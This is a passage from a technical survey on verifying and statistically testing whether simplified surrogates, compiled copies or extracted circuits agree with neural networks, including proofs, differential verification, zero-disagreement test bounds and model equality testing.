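A correct translation is harder to define when the programs use decimal numbers. In the earlier example from Chen and colleagues, the network computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 and its compiled copy computes 0.1x + 0.2. A validator that treats the numbers as exact can subtract 0.1x from both sides, find 0.2 on each, and accept the copy. But rounding makes the outputs differ slightly at x = 0, so a validator that requires identical outputs would reject this copy, along with all 18 compiled image classifiers the team measured.

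Instead, a validator can prove a limit on the difference between the outputs. Suppose x lies between 0 and 100. Both programs compute 0.1x in the same way, then the original rounds twice more and the copy once more (dividing by 1 adds no error). In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding a number below 16 changes it by less than 10⁻¹⁵, so the outputs differ by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Whether this limit also proves decision equivalence depends on the input domain. If the threshold for "yes" is 0.25, it does when x must be a whole number, because the exact scores (0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and so on) are always at least 0.05 from the threshold. If x can also be a fraction, the score can come as close to 0.25 as the computer's number format allows, so the limit no longer rules out a disagreement near x = 0.5.

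The same thing happens with real classifiers. Some photographs lie very near the border between "cat" and "dog", and a tiny change in the scores can flip their label. Because of these photographs, an attempt to prove that two slightly different networks always choose the same label will usually fail, however similar the networks are. It is more realistic to prove that they agree wherever the original is confident enough.

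Translation validation can also check code compiled for the specialised chips that run neural networks. Compilers often translate a whole operation, such as a network layer, into instructions for one of these chips, and most don't verify that step. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the original code and the chip's instructions give the same output for the same input. The hardest part is matching the loops, because the chip splits the work between parallel units and rearranges the data in memory. The paper's most complex case has 29 loops, nested up to seven deep. A person has to guide the matching. The solver also needs specific data sizes, so each proof covers only those sizes.

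### Two networks as one question

A compiled copy performs nearly the same steps as its original, so a validator can match them up. A network that someone has pruned and retrained may have no such correspondence with the original. The validator then has to ask the question directly:

Is there an x in X such that argmax M(x) ≠ argmax S(x)?

A validator can compare the surrogate with the learned system using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The constraints describe the input domain X, the calculations of both models, and the requirement that their decisions differ. A solution gives a counterexample, an input in X on which the decisions differ. If the solver shows that there is no solution, the models are decision-equivalent on X.

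This works best for networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z): they pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Consider a network with two of them,

M(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

and a surrogate S(x) = x. When x is positive, only the first unit is active and M(x) = x. When x is negative, only the second is active and M(x) = −x. The surrogate is therefore exact if the domain runs from 0 to 1. If it runs from −1 to 1, the solver can return x = −0.5, where the network outputs 0.5 and the surrogate −0.5.

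Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula, which solvers handle well. But there can be too many combinations to check one by one. Two units have at most four, while 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out many at once, but there is probably no shortcut that always works.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the time needed to decide whether two networks compute the same function grows only polynomially with their size if both have one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). If they have two hidden layers, or any larger fixed number, the problem is coNP-complete. This means that an input on which the networks differ is quick to check once found, but no known method can always establish quickly that there is no such input, and most computer scientists believe that no such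 method exists.

Allowing a small tolerance doesn't help. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking whether two ReLU networks always stay within ε of each other on a given domain is also coNP-complete. Some special cases are easier. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for three-layer networks of a restricted "bottleneck" shape, provided their parameters avoid certain coincidences. The hardness results are worst-case, so they don't rule out quick proofs for particular pairs of networks.

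Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* that verification is undecidable for transformers in general. They work instead with programs in C-RASP, a language related to the one Huang and colleagues used. C-RASP programs can count how often something has occurred so far in a string. For example, one recognises correctly nested brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end.

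To compare two of these programs, Jiang and colleagues translate both into Lustre, a language for processing streams of data, and give them the same input. They then use existing verification tools to try to prove that both programs accept exactly the same strings, of any length. This problem is also undecidable in general, but on their benchmarks, finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total. The method can show that a shortened program is equivalent to a longer one, but it doesn't show that either matches a trained transformer. The team learns its programs from example strings rather than from a network's parameters.

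### Tracking the difference

Verifiers for larger networks usually calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's output, rather than checking every combination of active units. These ranges are often wider than necessary, which makes it hard to compare two networks.

Suppose the original model computes max(0, 2x), the surrogate computes max(0, 1.99x), and x lies between 0 and 1. The original's output lies between 0 and 2, and the surrogate's between 0 and 1.99. Based on these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 2. But both models receive the same x, so the actual difference is 0.01x, which is at most 0.01.

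Verifiers that track the difference make use of this. They start with a difference of zero, because the inputs are identical, and calculate how much each layer can add. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the new difference is

(original's weights) × (difference so far) + (difference in weights) × (surrogate's values).

If the surrogate is a rounded copy, its weights hardly differ from the original's, so the last term stays small. A ReLU never increases the difference. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, both from 2020, introduced this approach. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that tracks the difference with zonotopes, geometric shapes that record how several quantities vary together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a small example in which the method compares two copies of the same network and gets a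 difference of exactly zero. Separate ranges for the two copies are too wide to prove that they are equivalent.

On networks that classify handwritten digits, tracking the difference between two networks let VeryDiff prove that their scores stay close over larger sets of inputs. But tracking slowed it down when it had to prove that the networks always choose the same label. This is probably because a small difference in scores guarantees the same label only when the top score has a clear lead, so the verifier also needs tight ranges for the scores themselves. Tracking helped on two groups of benchmarks when VeryDiff had to prove agreement only where the network was confident.

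### Circuits with a guarantee

A circuit consists of parts of the original network, so verifiers can compare the two in the same way. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use an existing verifier to check whether the two sets of scores stay within a tolerance δ of each other for every possible image in small neighbourhoods around chosen images.

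They find the circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time. They keep a removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the network. For comparison, they run the same procedure with a test on sampled inputs instead of a proof, then check whether the resulting circuits match the network across the whole neighbourhood.

| Images | Tested circuits that matched throughout | Average size, tested / proved | Average time, tested / proved |
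|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

The circuits found with proofs all matched throughout their neighbourhoods, as the method guarantees. The more useful finding is that the tested circuits often failed, even though they had passed their tests and the neighbourhoods were small. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, so the tests had usually allowed a few too many components to be removed. However, a tested circuit counts as a failure if even one point in its neighbourhood exceeds the tolerance, so these figures don't show what share of the inputs is affected.

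The result can also depend on what replaces the removed components. Researchers commonly set those components' outputs to zero or to an average value. Hadad and colleagues checked circuits found this way against every value the removed components could produce across a range of inputs, and between 33% and 63% of the circuits passed. Their verifier can also prove this kind of robustness, but this again takes much longer.

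A circuit can be proven faithful without being the only faithful circuit or the smallest. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, where each x is 0 or 1, and the network combines them with "exclusive or". The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the result is x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so all three look necessary. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that still outputs x₂.

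The networks in these experiments were small image classifiers. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models, and their method only works on networks that the verifiers can handle.

### Proving that disagreements are rare

A proof can also be useful if it shows only that the models agree on most inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The program "return the largest number" is a very simple surrogate for these networks. Because it is always right, a network's accuracy also measures how faithful the surrogate is to it. For example, a proof that a network is at least 95% accurate also proves that it disagrees with the program on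 at most 5% of inputs.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to try them all. Doing so gives the exact average accuracy, 99.92%, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the number of operations grows exponentially with the length of the input. To find shorter proofs, the team first worked out how the networks operate. The networks give more weight, or attention, to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in the list 11, 10, 10, 10, the 11 gets a little over half of the total.

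One proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only lists with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about the order. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than trying every input, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that relies on more of the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%. The networks' actual accuracy is still 99.92%, so the gap comes from the proof.

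The gap arises because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the parameters, and the proof has to assume their worst possible effect. Suppose ten irregularities can each move a score up or down by 1. If their directions are random, they will typically move it by about 3 in total, but a proof that doesn't include their directions has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues see this build-up of errors as a main obstacle to short proofs, and it is likely to be worse in networks with more layers.

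But the gap can also be used to measure the quality of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source. A faithful explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound, while a poor one makes the proof rely too much on worst-case assumptions.

### A verified circuit at the scale of GPT-2

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a preprint by an independent researcher, applies solvers to language models. One of its methods checks a proposed program in two steps, because the circuit itself is too complicated for the solver. A small ReLU network stands between the circuit and the program:

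- for every x in the domain, the small network makes the same decision as the circuit;
- for every x in the domain, the program makes the same decision as the small network.

If both links hold on the same domain, the program matches the circuit there. Somani checks the link to the circuit by going through a limited set of inputs and the link to the program with a solver. He tried this on two circuits, one for choosing a closing quotation mark and one for counting brackets. Each proposed program had agreed with its circuit on all the examples used to build it. The solver proved the bracket program correct for the whole domain but found a counterexample to the quotation program. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

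Somani also tried to find exact circuits in a transformer about the size of GPT-2 small. He extracted a circuit from one set of prompts, tested it on new ones, and then extracted the next circuit from all the prompts used so far. For choosing between square and curly closing brackets, the circuits scored 247 out of 256 on new prompts, then 255 out of 256, and finally 512 out of 512. But the last circuit had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text), so it hardly simplified the model. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections scored 511 out of 512. Both tasks require the same simple operation, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so a simple task does not guarantee a small exact circuit.

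He then changed the model to make verification easier. The starting model already replaced two standard operations that are difficult for solvers. He removed its 25 normalisation steps, which made it only slightly worse at predicting text, and replaced two attention heads with short symbolic programs. In earlier attempts, retraining had let the network bypass such programs, so this time he froze all the parameters outside the replaced heads. The resulting circuit for quotation marks needs one of the two programs and has only three connections.

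On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the verifier established that the circuit always picks the right quotation mark and that each connection is necessary for some of the prompts. It also established that the choice survives small changes to the model's final internal values. The circuit's score for each possible answer t is uₜ · r + bₜ, where r is the list of those values. If each value in r changes by at most ε, the lead of the winning answer y over another answer t shrinks by at most

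ε × (the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of u_y and uₜ).

The decision can't change as long as the lead is larger than this. For ε = 0.01, the lead was large enough on all 1,280 prompts. The complete verification took 66.61 seconds.

This result is real but narrow. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would show which mark it chooses, so the proof adds most in the part about small changes, where there are infinitely many cases. The proof doesn't cover prompts outside the list, and he reports a counterexample among them. The most important limit is that the verified circuit belongs to a model he modified for the purpose, so the proof is not evidence that the unmodified model contains a three-connection circuit of this kind.

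### What still needs testing

Somani's proofs are about a copy of the circuit that uses exact fractions, but the model itself runs in PyTorch, a standard neural network library that rounds numbers. He therefore tested the two against each other and found that their scores differed by at most about 10⁻⁸. This is good evidence when the domain is a fixed list of prompts, because every prompt can be tested, but the result could change with different hardware or software.

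An earlier step in the project shows why the comparison is necessary. After removing the normalisation steps, Somani merged what remained of them into neighbouring parts of the model. The two versions were algebraically equal, but their outputs at first differed noticeably because he had compared them in a 16-bit number format that rounds heavily. When he repeated the merge and comparison at higher precision, the largest difference in the scores was less than 0.0001.

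In ordinary software, mistakes outside the proof itself are common enough to matter. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) with machine-checked proofs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk. The study found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. For a neural network and its surrogate, the equivalent places to test are the code that exports the neural network to the verifier, the code that prepares its inputs, and the description of the input domain.

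## How much confidence do tests without a disagreement give?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously said that testing shows "the presence, not the absence, of bugs" (quoted in Lee and Böhme, *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, 2025). Even a million agreements between a surrogate and its original can't rule out a difference on the next input. But if the million inputs were a random sample, frequent disagreement is very unlikely, and statistics can give an upper bound on the disagreement rate at a chosen confidence level.

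### The zero-disagreement bound

If the disagreement probability is p, the two models agree on all of n independent random inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surrogate with p = 1%. It passes 100 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 100 agreements are weak evidence that p is below 1%.

To get an upper bound on p, we look for the value at which a clean run would have been a 5% fluke:

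(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Three thousand tests without a disagreement therefore give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the disagreement rate p, with 95% confidence. This means that if p were above the bound, at least 95% of runs of 3,000 tests would reveal a disagreement. The probability that p is below 0.1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what we believed about the surrogate before testing it.

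| To show that p is below | Tests needed, 95% confidence | Tests needed, 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 95 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but making the bound p ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

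By this formula, a small test set gives only a loose bound even when it produces no disagreements. The image classifiers that Chen and colleagues compiled kept every label on 100 test images, which bounds p at only about 3% for each combination of model, compiler and chip. A larger test set can give a useful bound despite a few disagreements. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one disagreement and 6.3/n after two, so one disagreement in 3,000 tests puts p below 0.16%.

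### Why very low rates are so hard to show

A surrogate that has a 0.1% chance of disagreeing with the original on each use has about a 63% chance of disagreeing at least once in 1,000 uses. Where a single failure can kill people, engineers require much lower rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight-control program whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. The program handles ten inputs per second, or 360,000 per flight, so its failure probability per input must be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If it just met this target, a tester running one copy at normal speed would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

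Testers could try to shorten the process by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

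Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the faults that remain are those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the only way to be confident in it is to run the repaired program for a long time. Likewise, each time a surrogate's builder changes it to remove a disagreement, the count of tests without a disagreement has to restart from zero.

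Faster testing helps more. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input per month in operation could reach the flight-control standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that this helps with real-time software, partly because checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Differential testing largely avoids that difficulty because the original system supplies the answer to compare against. AWS compared its two authorisation engines on 10¹⁵ requests in about twelve days. If those requests had been independent draws from a fixed distribution, they would give an upper bound on p of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost exactly the flight-control target.

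There is no fixed level of reliability beyond which tests are useless. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and deny that they ever proposed such a limit. They accept that faster computers have made much longer test runs feasible, but say that the doubt then moves to whether the test setup can be trusted. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the comparator is broken and reports agreement whatever the outputs, a longer run of agreements does not reduce that chance.

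### What prior knowledge adds

People who test a surrogate usually know something about it already, such as how it was built and how well similar surrogates have performed. A Bayesian calculation expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over p, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first apply this to an observer who has no useful prior knowledge. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer's probability that it will survive for a further time t is

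t₀/(t₀ + t).

If a system has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will last as long again. Likewise, after 3,000 tests without a disagreement, we should give about even odds that the next 3,000 will also show none. This is close to what the 3/n bound suggests, and Littlewood and Strigini find that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong.

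With a stronger prior, the conclusion can depend mostly on what the observer believed before testing. Suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a surrogate is exact, meaning that its disagreement rate p is 0. Ann thinks that if it isn't exact, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After n agreements, her probability that it is exact is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.97% for n = 3,000. Ben thinks that if the surrogate isn't exact, it disagrees with the learned system on one input in 100,000. Such a surrogate would pass 3,000 tests 97% of the time, so his probability rises only from 50% to 51%.

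For a carefully built surrogate, Ben's prior is often more reasonable. A mistake that affected many inputs would have shown up during development, so any that remains is probably something like a rare tie that the two models break differently. Raising confidence from 51% to near certainty then takes either hundreds of thousands more tests or a different kind of evidence, such as a proof about the translation.

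A cautious assessor may not want to commit to a full prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a method that requires only a few stated beliefs and uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that p is at most one in 10,000, and then sees 10,000 agreements. The method guarantees a probability of only about 36% that the next 10,000 tests will also all agree, which is lower than the 50% for complete ignorance. The least favourable prior concentrates on values of p that are small enough to be consistent with the agreements so far but large enough to produce disagreements later.

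### What the bound assumes

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ requires independent tests. Suppose someone makes 3,000 test images by adjusting the brightness of each of 100 photographs in 30 ways. If the models nearly always agree on all 30 versions of a photograph or on none, the tester has in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

A fair sample can contain repeated inputs. If a tenth of all real requests are identical, about a tenth of the sample should be too. But related inputs can also arrive together. A customer's program may send AWS the same request millions of times in a row, so the 10¹⁵ requests probably carry less information than 10¹⁵ independent draws would.

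*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a conservative assessor who has weak prior evidence and doubts that the tests are independent may eventually lose confidence as clean tests accumulate, because a very long clean run is also what one would expect from an unreliable program whose tests closely resemble one another. But under the prior beliefs that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers, such doubts hardly change the confidence gained from clean tests. One can't determine statistically in advance how much these doubts matter, so it is safer to generate independent inputs wherever possible.

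The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the tests were drawn. When the Cedar team improved its generator, the old tests remained evidence about the kinds of input the old generator produced. If a surrogate is later used on inputs from a different source, the bound does not automatically apply to them.

Finally, the same input must always give the same result. Li and colleagues checked this for compiled image classifiers. Running the same batch of images again, or changing their order, never changed a label. But when they ran the images one at a time instead of in batches of 256, 4 of 25,088 labels changed for one classifier and 1 of 25,600 for another. The compiler had used different code for different batch sizes. A bound measured at one batch size may therefore not hold at another, which matters when trying to show that p is below 10⁻⁴.

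### Choosing among many surrogates

People often build many candidate surrogates and keep the one that does best on the tests. The simple bound then no longer holds, because with enough candidates, a bad one will probably pass by luck. Among 1,000 surrogates that each disagree with the original on 1% of inputs, about 370 would pass 100 tests.

The correction is straightforward. Call a surrogate bad if its disagreement probability is above ε. Its chance of passing n tests is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If there are K candidates, the chance that any bad one passes is at most K times as large. To keep this below δ, we need

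n ≥ ln(K/δ)/ε.

The number of tests required grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, it is about 3,000 for one candidate, about 9,900 for a thousand, and about 16,800 for a million.

K has to include every surrogate that the search could have returned, even those it never tried, and the tester has to fix that set before seeing the tests. Short programs need fewer tests because there are fewer of them. If the search is limited to programs of exactly 100 bits, K is 2¹⁰⁰, and about 72,300 tests are enough. A network with millions of adjustable parameters has so many possible versions that the formula usually requires an impractical number of tests.

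The simpler solution is to choose the surrogate with one set of tests and then check it with fresh ones. The 3/n bound then applies again, however many candidates there were. Somani did this for the last of his bracket circuits, which matched the model on all 512 new prompts. If he drew those prompts independently, p is below about 0.6% for that kind of prompt. But if a surrogate fails the fresh tests and its builder uses them to improve it, the improved version needs another fresh set.

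### Models with random outputs

When a language model picks its words partly at random, even an identical copy will often give a different answer to the same prompt. The tester therefore has to check whether each answer is as likely from one model as from the other.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, describes a way to check whether a company is running the language model it advertises. Companies sell access to these models through an API, which lets customers send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model itself. Gao and colleagues collect answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, then run a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution.

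Simply counting how often each answer occurs would not work, because there are too many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10²³⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens, and most would never occur even once. The team's test measures how similar the answers are instead. If P is the trusted distribution and Q is the API's, it estimates

(average similarity of two answers from P) + (average similarity of two answers from Q) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each).

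This quantity is called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, and it is zero when P and Q are equal. Suppose both models answer only "yes" or "no", and two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If P gives each answer half the time and Q answers "yes" 90% of the time, the result is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. With a limited number of answers, chance alone will produce some difference. A common way to account for this is to shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the original groups.

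The similarity measure determines which differences the test can find. Gao and colleagues use one based on Hamming distance, which compares two texts position by position. Suppose one model writes "aa" or "bb" with equal probability and the other writes "ab" or "ba" with equal probability. If similarity is the number of matching positions, the average similarity is 1 both within each model and between the two, so the discrepancy is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Real language models are unlikely to differ so neatly, but the example shows that different distributions can have zero discrepancy.

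Finding no difference is weak evidence if the sample is small. A tester who wants to claim that two models are nearly the same should therefore state how large a difference the test would probably have detected.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The tester also generates about 100 answers from the trusted copy and ranks the API's answer among them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. *DiFR* contrasts such tests with those in which both models use the same random seed, the number that determines their random choices. Two identical models should then make the same choices, apart from small effects of rounding, so the tester can compare single answers again. But the tester must control the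 seed, which a customer may not be able to do.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is good enough

Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable if a tester checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are convincing, which a tester may want to do when running both models takes a lot of computation. A 95% interval misses the true value of p up to 5% of the time at each check, so over ten checks the chance of at least one miss can be as high as 50%. A tester who stops at the first favourable result is especially likely to be misled.

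Li and colleagues' *ProCerDCL*, a preprint about compiled neural networks, shows how to avoid this. The user sets a tolerance θ for p, a margin η and an error limit δ. The method compares the labels from the original and compiled models on random inputs, keeps upper and lower bounds on p, and ends in one of three ways:

- It accepts if the upper bound falls to θ or below.
- It rejects if the lower bound rises above θ + η.
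- It abstains if neither has happened after a preset maximum number of tests.

One way to allow for repeated looks is to divide the error limit among them. With ten looks and a limit of 1%, each interval can have at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 1%. Another way is to use a confidence sequence, a set of wider intervals designed to all hold at once. In 12,000 trial runs with known values of p, the method gave one wrong verdict.

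The team used a tolerance of 10⁻³ to check 21 image-classification tasks, with 20 images per task and two compilers. Of the 840 checks, 817 ended in acceptance, 19 in abstention and 4 in rejection. Half of the checks needed at least 13,312 tests, compared with the 4,603 in the table above for a single run with no disagreements at 99% confidence. The extra tests are needed because the method examines the results repeatedly during testing and tolerates an occasional disagreement. The error limit applies to each check separately, so the result does not give 99% confidence that all 817 acceptances are correct.

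Each verdict covers only random perturbations within a set distance of one chosen image. One real compiler bug changed the labels of only 52 out of 10,000 unperturbed test images, yet the method rejected the faulty version around all 30 images it checked. Li and colleagues point out that comparing labels on 1,000 ordinary test images would also have exposed this bug about 99% of the time. Another real bug changed 1,942 of the 10,000 labels. The method rejected that faulty version around 21 images, abstained on six and accepted it around three, where the bug had little effect. A compiled model can therefore be correctly accepted around one image even though it gives the wrong label to nearly a fifth of ordinary images.

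### What a search has yet to find

The methods so far count disagreements. Another approach uses the other behaviour observed during the tests. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. The paper compares a fuzzing campaign to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species is some feature of the program's behaviour, such as the path the input takes through the code. If the latest captures still include many species new to the survey, there are probably more to find.

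The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test will reveal a new species is about

f₁/n.

If f₁ species have each been seen exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test finds a new species is about f₁/n. This is because exactly f₁ of the n tests share their species with no other test, so each of those would have been a discovery had it come last. If 10,000 tests include 12 species seen only once, the chance of a new one is about 0.12%. When any new bug would also count as a new species, the next test can't be more likely to find a bug than to find a new species.

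The estimate can be far too high when one input reveals many species at once. In Lee and Böhme's example, the species are blocks of code. The first test runs 23 blocks that are all new, so the formula gives 23, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that run at least one block seen only once. On eight real programs, the typical error of this estimate was a fifth of the formula's.

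It isn't obvious what should count as a species for a neural network and its surrogate. One option is the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, but in a large network nearly every input may have its own pattern, which would keep the estimate close to 100%. Another option is the branch that an input follows in a surrogate decision tree. There are few enough branches that tests could reach them all, but the network may agree with the tree on one input in a branch and disagree on the next, so reaching every branch would not rule out new disagreements.

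Guided search adds a further difficulty, because the test distribution changes as a tool such as NEZHA learns from earlier results. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the campaign, an effect that Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They propose estimators that account for it. In Böhme's earlier experiments, with a total of 8.2 months of guided fuzzing on six programs, the standard estimators still worked reasonably well.

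Even a good estimate of this kind is about what the search will find, not how often users will meet a disagreement. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes such an estimate as the probability that an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a no more efficient fuzzer will discover a vulnerability that the tester missed. If a guided search finds 1,000 disagreements in a million tests, p may be far below 0.1%, because many of the disagreements may be variations on a single input. If it finds none, that is probably better evidence that no disagreement is easy to find than a million random tests would be, but the 3/n bound does not apply. A tester who needs both kinds of evidence can use guided search to look for counterexamples and a separate random sample to estimate p.

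## When can a finite set of tests settle equivalence?

The upper bound on p never reaches zero, however many agreements a random sample contains. If the tests leave any part of the domain untried, some function matches the original on all of them and differs elsewhere. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, describe this problem for machines that read a sequence of inputs. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine can match the original for the first N and differ after that. For example, Huang and colleagues tested their programs on strings of up to 150 characters. A program could match the network on all of them and output "a" for anything longer.

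Tests alone can't rule out such a program, but an assumption that restricts what the two models can be may do so. A finite number of tests can then prove the models equivalent, and the number needed depends on how much the assumption rules out.

### Trying every input

The easiest case is a small finite domain. An alphabet of six symbols gives 335,922 strings of one to seven symbols, and testing them all takes a third of a second at a million comparisons per second. If both systems are deterministic, agreement on every string proves equivalence on that domain as surely as a solver would. Enumeration can also be faster than a solver. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes a check that researchers completed by enumeration after a solver had failed to finish in eight hours.

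However, testing every input soon becomes impractical. At the same speed, testing all strings of up to ten symbols takes 73 seconds, but testing all strings of up to twenty takes 139 years. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which take 72 minutes to test, but a function of two such numbers would take about 585,000 years. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades.

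### Functions of a known form

If both models are linear, far fewer tests are enough, even on an infinite domain. Suppose each model takes two numbers and computes ax + by + c, and the original outputs 2 at (0, 0), 5 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). Then c = 2, a = 3 and b = −1. Any linear surrogate that gives the same three outputs has the same coefficients, so it agrees with the original everywhere. A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 coefficients, and d + 1 suitable tests determine them.

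The choice of test points matters because agreement at some points can imply agreement at others. The functions 3x − y + 2 and x + y + 2 agree at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and every other point where x = y, but at (1, 0) the first equals 5 and the second equals 3. Three test points can settle equivalence for two-input functions of this form only if the points do not lie on one line.

Similar results exist for some nonlinear models. *For Differential Equations with r Parameters, 2r+1 Experiments Are Enough for Identification* (Sontag, 2003) considers systems described by differential equations of a known form with r unknown parameters. If the measurements are exact, 2r + 1 experiments reveal everything that any experiment could reveal about the parameters, and almost any choice of experiments will do. Seven experiments are therefore enough for a system with three unknown parameters.

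### Random tests of polynomials

For polynomials, random tests can give near certainty of complete equality. The arithmetic has to take place in a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1 for a prime q, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by q. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma applies to two different polynomials of degree at most d. At a point chosen at random from such a field, they agree with probability at most

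d/q.

Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, can agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d and so has at most d zeros.

The polynomials (x + y)² and x² + y² differ by 2xy. With q = 7, this difference is zero only if x or y is zero, which happens at 13 of the 49 possible points, just under the limit of 2/7. Ten independent tests would all miss the difference with probability below four in a million. With a prime near a million, a single test would miss it with probability of about two in a million.

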